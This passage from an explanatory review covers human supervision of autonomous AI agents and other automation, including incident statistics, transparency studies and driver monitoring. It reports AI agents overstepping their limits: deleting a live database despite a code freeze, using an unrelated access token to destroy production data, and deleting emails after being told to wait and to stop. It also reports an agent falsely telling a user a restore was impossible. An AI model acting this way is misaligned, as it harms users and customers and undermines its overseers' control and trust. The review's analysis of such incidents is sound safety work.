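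| Failed intervention or handoff | Someone tried to stop the agent or pass control to a person, and it didn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People could not undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moved away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose carried over to others | 16 | 28 |
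| Dependency | Users came to rely on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to do | 49 | 5 |

Every type of failure occurs at both low and high autonomy, but Wang and colleagues found that it takes a different form at each level. An undetected failure at low autonomy is usually an error in a finished piece of work. For example, a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government contained invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error can spread before anyone checks the work. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

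The finding that higher autonomy needs no new categories has limited support. The researchers built their categories from a collection in which almost two-thirds of the incidents were at low autonomy, and they acknowledged that starting with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Most of the high-autonomy incidents also come from the later part of the 2016–2026 record, so some of the differences in form may be due to newer products rather than higher autonomy.

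### Fifty-four failures that nobody had time to stop

The bands differ most in failures that were visible but left no time to intervene, with 6 at low autonomy and 54 at high. Wang and colleagues drew no conclusions from any of these counts about how often failures occur, including whether this kind is more common with autonomous agents. Like crash records, the collections mostly leave out failures that people caught and work that went well.

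In some of the 54 incidents, supervisors could do almost nothing about the failure. Even an alert person would have been too late, as in the fastest plant failures Bainbridge describes, so these incidents are not evidence of out-of-the-loop performance loss.

There were 19 incidents of limited visibility in each autonomy band. At low autonomy, users typically missed a single action or setting, as when an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, they lost track of a whole job. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop, and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. The equal counts don't show that autonomy has no effect on visibility, for the same reason that the counts of 6 and 54 don't show a ninefold increase.

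Undetected failures show the opposite pattern, with 114 at low autonomy and 38 at high autonomy. A failure can enter a database only if somebody eventually notices it, and an error among hundreds of automated steps may be the least likely to be noticed. The lower count at high autonomy therefore may not mean that people catch agents' errors more easily.

The dependency counts, 49 at low autonomy and 5 at high autonomy, are the easiest to misread because this type combines two very different problems. Most of the low-autonomy cases involve people who became attached to a chatbot or relied on its advice. The high-autonomy cases, which include the Williston crash, are closer to complacency. Five cases are very weak evidence of whether people become more complacent as agents become more autonomous. To judge that, we would need to know how often users checked their agents and how often they should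 have, which press reports seldom cover.

### Three deletions and their original accounts

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had put a freeze on changes. He seems to have discovered this afterwards. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he warned of "hell to pay" if the agent had deleted the database since his last session. If he did discover it afterwards, he wasn't watching the agent when it failed, so this was not a case of someone reacting slowly to a failure they were monitoring.

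The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and he believed it until he found that the restore function worked. According to The Stack, Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that this function reversed database changes. Lemkin's mistake resembles automation bias, although it delayed the repair rather than causing the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported that Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Replit now keeps its editor connected to a development database after a user publishes an application, so further changes do not directly alter live data.

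In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the cloud host, Railway, did not ask for confirmation.

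ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. Crane doesn't mention this in his account. Monitoring would hardly have helped, because in those nine seconds he would have had to notice the command, realise that it affected live data, and stop a request that Railway was already carrying out.

The third case involves OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions by chat. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. According to her posts, quoted in Willison's *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6.00 pm what was going on. By 6.03 she had told it to stop in three different ways, and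 it was still issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

This incident is more plausibly an example of overtrust than of slow detection or diagnosis, since Yue noticed the failure and tried to intervene within minutes. Goldman (2026) reported that the same process had worked for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue called relying on it a "rookie mistake".

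All three deletions may have done less lasting damage than the first reports suggested. Lemkin got his database back. Wang and colleagues used PocketOS as an example of an agent destroying the means of undoing its own actions, because the backups disappeared along with the data. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered everything. Accounts of Yue's inbox disagree. Goldman reported that the agent deleted all of it, Wang's team put the loss at more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. In another case, though, Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

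Even a reversible deletion can hurt people who never used the agent. Euronews (2026) reported that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Crane wrote that customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. In another incident in the study, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. These cases show that broad authority can increase the damage from each failure, but they do not show that total harm rises.

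### Do agents have modes?

A user who knows exactly how an agent is set up and gives it a clear instruction may be very surprised if it disobeys, but is not confused about its mode. To tell disobedience from mode confusion, we can ask whether an accurate display of the agent's settings, permissions and remembered instructions would have corrected the user's expectation in time.

The clearest example in the study is from the low-autonomy band. Meta's AI app published some users' personal conversations in a public feed without the users fully realising it. The effect of their words depended on a setting, as it did with the digits Flight 148's captain entered, and a clearer display could have prevented the mistake.

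Yue's inbox is the best example involving an agent that acts alone. Willison quoted Yue as saying that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and that this lost her instruction to wait for approval. She still believed that the agent would only make suggestions, but its working memory no longer contained any instruction to hold back. She was in much the same position as a pilot whose autopilot has left a mode without a command. A list of the instructions the agent was still following would have revealed the change. This interpretation depends on Yue's diagnosis being correct, since an agent can also ignore an instruction it still has.

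Her attempts to stop the agent may have involved a second confusion. OpenClaw treated a few words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait", as commands to halt if the user sent them alone. Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" to its list of commands, and OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* includes "Stop don't do anything". This suggests that the software had handled her messages as ordinary conversation, and that the single word "stop" might have worked. If so, Yue could not see whether the chat box was treating her messages as commands or as conversation.

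The effect of a message sent during a task can still depend on the set-up. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), users on supported connections can correct the agent's work without waiting for the model to finish its response. Someone used to this might expect it to work on a connection that doesn't support it.

In the PocketOS deletion, Crane did not know that the token he had created to manage web addresses could also delete data. He wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab agreed that Railway had not made the token's scope obvious. The token's powers had not changed, so his mistake was more like knowing that level 2 is on and misunderstanding what it does than like losing track of a mode.

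The PocketOS agent may also have disobeyed an instruction, but this is less clear than its "confession" implies. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. The agent certainly went beyond its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible reason afterwards even if that reason did not influence what it did.

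The failure of Lemkin's code freeze could be a case of mode confusion or of disobedience by the agent. He later wrote that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in tools like Replit's. If he had thought that the freeze locked the database, he was wrong about the state of the system, and a display showing that the agent could still make changes would have corrected him. If he knew that the freeze was only a request typed into a chat, the agent disobeyed him, and his mistake was to trust it too much. His posts don't make clear which he believed at the time.

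A setting can also fail to work as labelled. Crane reported that a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a serious bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves. A user affected by such a bug is right about which mode they selected, so the automation surprise comes from a fault. Willison found a safer mismatch when he started a remote Claude Code session with an option that should have let the agent act without asking. The program accepted the option but kept asking for approval, which made the mismatch obvious. If the agent had instead skipped approvals he expected, he might have noticed only after it had caused damage.

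An agent's behavior is harder to predict than an autopilot's when only instructions limit it. A pilot who knows the active mode and its rules can usually predict what the aircraft will do, but a user who knows that an agent still has the instruction "do not delete anything" can conclude only that deletion is less likely. A permission that other software enforces, such as an access token that does not allow deletion, works more like an autopilot mode. Engineers could therefore use model checking to look for mismatches between such permissions and what users believe about them, but they could not use it to determine whether the agent will follow instructions.

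Longer jobs probably create more chances for this kind of confusion. Yue's test inbox was small enough for the agent to retain her instruction, so she could not tell from weeks of success there what would happen in a large one.

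## Tests of designs meant to keep supervisors engaged

A display of her agent's current instructions might have helped Yue. If designs like this let people handle failures well while a machine does most of the work, greater autonomy need not make supervision worse. To show that a design does this, an experiment has to measure whether people perform better with it when the automation is wrong. Many experiments instead measure something easier, such as whether people trust the automation or follow its advice.

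### Showing what the automation is doing

Wickens considered two reasons why people might lose track of highly automated systems. One is that they no longer choose the actions, in which case designers have to give them back some of the work and lose part of the benefit of automation. The other is that they cannot see what the automation is doing. In that case, a display that shows this more clearly, which researchers call a transparent display, could help them handle failures while the machine does as much as before. Wickens called this possibility a "free lunch".

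An experiment with a simulated robot arm tested the first remedy. Some people steered the arm by hand along a guidance line, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six trials without a fault, the system received wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best routine performance and the worst performance in the failure. The line alone also improved routine performance, and Wickens reported that it did very little harm when it was wrong. Giving up some automation can therefore be a fairly good tradeoff, even though it lowers routine performance.

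A study tested the second remedy with 48 people experienced in air traffic control. An automated aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. The usual radar display shows traffic from above, which makes it hard to see whether a recommended climb will bring an aircraft too close to another. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would cause a new conflict.

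Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, reported that the automated aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 per cent compared with manual work and reduced workload by 46.4 per cent. When the aid first failed, the vertical situation display, which gives a side view, offset the loss of performance by 30 per cent. The display also slightly improved routine performance, so it passes the test, but the size of its benefit is less clear. Wickens described the reduction in the loss at failure as large, but if the display recovered only 30 per cent, most of the loss remained. The experiment also didn't test the failure of a less automated aid, so it can't show whether the display removed the extra loss caused by automating decisions.

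The side view gave controllers the data they needed to check the advice. Other kinds of transparency, which explain the automation's reasoning or show its confidence, have a more mixed record. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave students an aid for avoiding ship collisions. Students who had learned which factors the aid considered followed its advice more often and avoided the other ship by a wider margin than students in an earlier experiment. But this aid also used different rules from the earlier one, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence brought no benefit.

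The aid was right in 28 of the 32 cases that required a turn, so students who followed it more often would do better on average even if they caught fewer of its mistakes. Greater compliance is therefore poor evidence that students respond better when the aid fails. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but in some experiments it had no benefit or made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

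Reviews of this research disagree too. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens reported that 12 of 15 studies found that transparency reduced the performance loss caused by automation failures, and none found that it increased the loss. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, as summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. However, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Ten varied studies can easily miss a real benefit, so this result is a reason for doubt but not evidence that transparency doesn't work.

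Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the people and machines studied. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found promising effects of transparency when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, usually without extra workload. Twelve of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task.

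Experiments with professionals give more reason for caution about highly autonomous systems. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what individual automatic controllers and protection systems were doing. In the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, the benefits did not reappear. Van de Merwe and colleagues noted that crews with the displays in the third experiment even detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

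The crews may have monitored the information about what the automation was doing instead of the plant. But the third experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and the placement of this information. In the first two, some of the information was right next to the components it concerned, while in the third the crews had to look at separate screens, so better placement might have helped.

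Transparency may also help drivers. In a simulator study with 48 people, Wang (2026), in *From awareness to intent*, tested displays projected into the driver's view of the road that showed either what the car had detected or what it planned to do. The displays improved situation awareness, which in turn improved takeovers, and marking detected objects improved awareness the most. If the car has not marked a pedestrian, the driver can see a reason to brake without having to work out why the car plans to continue.

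### Handing the task back

Another remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people supervised an automated engine monitor while they steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation. All groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so, and a control group kept the automation on throughout. Once the automation was back on, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more of its failures.

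This is good evidence that people can get better at detecting failures without a permanent cut in automation, since the manual period took up only ten of the 90 minutes. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or how often people would need to repeat the exercise. Participants also only had to notice faults, not diagnose them or take control of an aircraft.

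Handing back the task can increase total harm even when it works. Suppose that automation misses 1 per cent of engine faults, its supervisor catches 30 per cent of those, and a person working by hand misses 5 per cent. Of 1,000 faults, automation and supervisor together miss seven. If the person takes over for a ninth of the time, and this practice doubles their detection of the automation's failures to 60 per cent, they and the machine miss

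*(111 × 0.05) + (889 × 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 9.*

The supervisor has become much better at handling failures, but two more faults get through because the supervisor misses so many when working by hand. When automation is far better than people at the task, it makes more sense for them to practise in a simulator or when mistakes do little damage.

Practice in a simulator can also include automation failures. Wickens recommended that people experience one in training, so that their first doesn't happen at work. The first-failure effect makes it plausible that this helps, but the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests, from rather little data, that the extra caution following a failure may fade after a single success.

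Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does in response to events, the operator's performance or an estimate of the operator's state, such as workload. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies and found average improvements of about 0.30 standard deviations in safety and failure management (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), about 0.35 in task performance and about 0.50 in workload.

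The figure for failure management combines responses to failures with situation awareness scores, and some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual control rather than with fixed automation. It therefore doesn't show how much adaptive automation would help someone supervising a highly autonomous system.

Systems that responded to the operator's state brought the largest gains, and those that responded to the operator's performance brought the smallest. Johnson suggested that operators may resent a machine that takes over as soon as they make a small mistake. In the 1996 experiment, poor performance instead led the machine to give work back to the operator. Many adaptive systems are meant mainly to relieve busy operators rather than to keep idle ones in practice.

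Adaptive automation can also cause mode confusion because it adds changes the operator did not command. An operator may fail to act because they expect the machine to step in, as it did last time. The effect of adaptive automation on skill is largely unknown. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after the automation was gone; one found no difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

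### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers have mostly chosen to monitor drivers' attention and warn them when it lapses. In road tests reported in *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (Kazmierczak, 2022), cars that used a camera warned drivers who were looking down 50 seconds sooner than cars that only sensed steering wheel movements. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about nine-tenths of a mile in that time. The cameras were also harder to fool, but neither kind of system switched off the automation when a driver remained distracted.

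A month-long trial of Tesla's Autopilot shows how drivers adapt to poorly designed attention reminders. Mueller and colleagues found that from the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. The share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel around the initial reminders rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said drivers do "exactly" what a system trains them to do, even if that is only nudging the wheel.

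The reminders also had drawbacks for attentive drivers. In about half of the cases where researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began, but the driver had not turned the wheel enough for the sensor to detect the hand. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before an initial reminder and 56 per cent of the time during it, because many looked at the display instead.

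Penalties seemed to change behaviour. Nine of the 16 lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the last, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Mueller and colleagues took the way drivers adapted as a sign that stronger safeguards could teach safer habits. That is plausible if watching the road is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, but their trial did not test such a system.

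A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but it cannot measure whether a driver understands what they see. In Volvo's test-track experiment, some drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle because they expected the car to avoid it. Monitoring can reduce complacency, but it does not correct this kind of overtrust.

Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The design is promising because it gives drivers something to do, but the survey recorded what owners said they would do rather than how they drove, and drivers who like to steer may choose these cars.

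Annoyance may be a smaller obstacle to driver monitoring than designers fear. According to Automotive Dive, only 4 per cent of Subaru drivers in an IIHS study reported turning off a driver-monitoring camera system that works whether or not any automation is on. Their main complaints were that it was annoying or gave too many alerts.

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, federal performance standards and changes to reduce speeding with the system on. These are proposals, and only the last would reduce the damage from a crash even if the driver was still inattentive. Inattention remains a concern with other systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had asked the US auto safety agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

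### Making people think about an AI's work

Designers of AI agents can make the user do some of the thinking before work goes ahead, as Balepur and colleagues did with the limited chatbot in their experiment. The chatbot's users understood their code better but produced less complete programs, which repeats the older trade-off between involvement and routine performance. It is unknown whether they would also have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

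A gentler design might ask users to write down what they expect before they see the agent's answer. A scientist who has predicted that a fly's left and right legs will alternate can spot a graph in which they don't. The prompt would help much less if the user had no idea what to expect, like the developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language because it looked right. Users might also learn to type anything that dismisses the prompt, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. None of the agent experiments described earlier tested such a prompt.

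Feedback about missed errors has slightly more direct support. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent faults after seeing their earlier results. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. In ordinary work, someone also has to find the errors before telling the user about them, unless an employer plants some.

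Asking for approval less often could help if the remaining requests include most of the damaging ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them damaging, and its tired user catches six of those. A filter that passes on only 50 requests, including 18 damaging ones, raises the damaging share from 2 to 36 per cent. If the user now catches 80 per cent of the 18, they stop about 14 instead of six, although they never see the two damaging requests that the filter missed.

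Detection would plausibly improve in this way, because research on rare events has found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the filter has to recognise which requests are dangerous. If it showed the user only five of the 20 damaging requests, a user who caught all five would still stop fewer than the tired user did. Researchers should therefore test the filter and its user together, and count the damaging actions that still go through.

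Plans and summaries can help a user regain their understanding of a long job, but if they replace the evidence, they have the same weakness as the nuclear crews' separate displays. A summary written by the agent will usually leave out a mistake the agent didn't notice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, but explanations didn't, so a summary should probably link each claim to something the user can check, such as a test result or the original data.

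### Designs that do not need a rescuer

If people can't reliably catch failures in time, designers can try to make catching them unnecessary, for example by limiting what the system can do. An access token without permission to delete data would have stopped the PocketOS deletion no matter how closely Crane was watching. The limit has to be in software that the agent can't override, because the agent may not follow an instruction given in a chat.

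Limits on an agent's permissions don't prevent mistakes in the work it is allowed to do, such as a wrong average in a report. They also make the agent less useful, which tempts people to grant broader permissions to get a job done. Users can still be wrong about which limits apply, as Crane was about his token, so the system needs to display them clearly.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch mistakes. If PocketOS's host had kept deleted data for 30 days, Crane would have had a month to notice the deletion. Replit's separation of development and live databases goes further, because the agent can damage a test copy without affecting customers. Both are established engineering measures, though the incident reports don't measure how much harm they prevent.

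Restoring a database can't undo a password leak or help a customer who was left without a rental car the day before. A backup also doesn't help if it expires before anyone notices the error. Users who believe that every action is reversible may check less, which is sensible only if they are right and the system keeps backups where the agent can't delete them.

The third approach is to have the automation reach a safe state by itself. Some level 2 cars already do this in a limited way. Mueller and colleagues described systems that slow the car to a crawl or stop it if the driver ignores repeated warnings, usually while keeping it in its lane. Some also call for help. This protects a driver who has fainted better than a warning alone. But a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, and the system will not react to a distracted driver who still passes the monitor's checks.

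A fully self-reliant system has to detect its own failures, not just the driver's. For failures that do equal damage, it does better than human supervision if

*share of failures the machine detects and handles safely > share that a supervisor would have caught.*

If a supervisor would catch 80 of every 100 failures, 20 get through. Replacing the supervisor with a machine that safely handles 90 of them cuts that number to 10, but a machine that handles only 70 raises it to 30. Designers therefore need to measure how well the machine handles its failures before they remove the supervisor, because a machine can be very reliable in ordinary conditions and still be poor at recognising when it has gone wrong.

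Where this approach works, no one has to take back manual control, so slow takeovers and faded driving or flying skills no longer cause harm. Passengers also don't need to know which mode is active. The approach doesn't address failures that the system does not detect, as when Waymo cars drove into a construction closure. People still maintain the system, decide where it may operate and answer its requests for help, so they can still trust it too much or check it too little.
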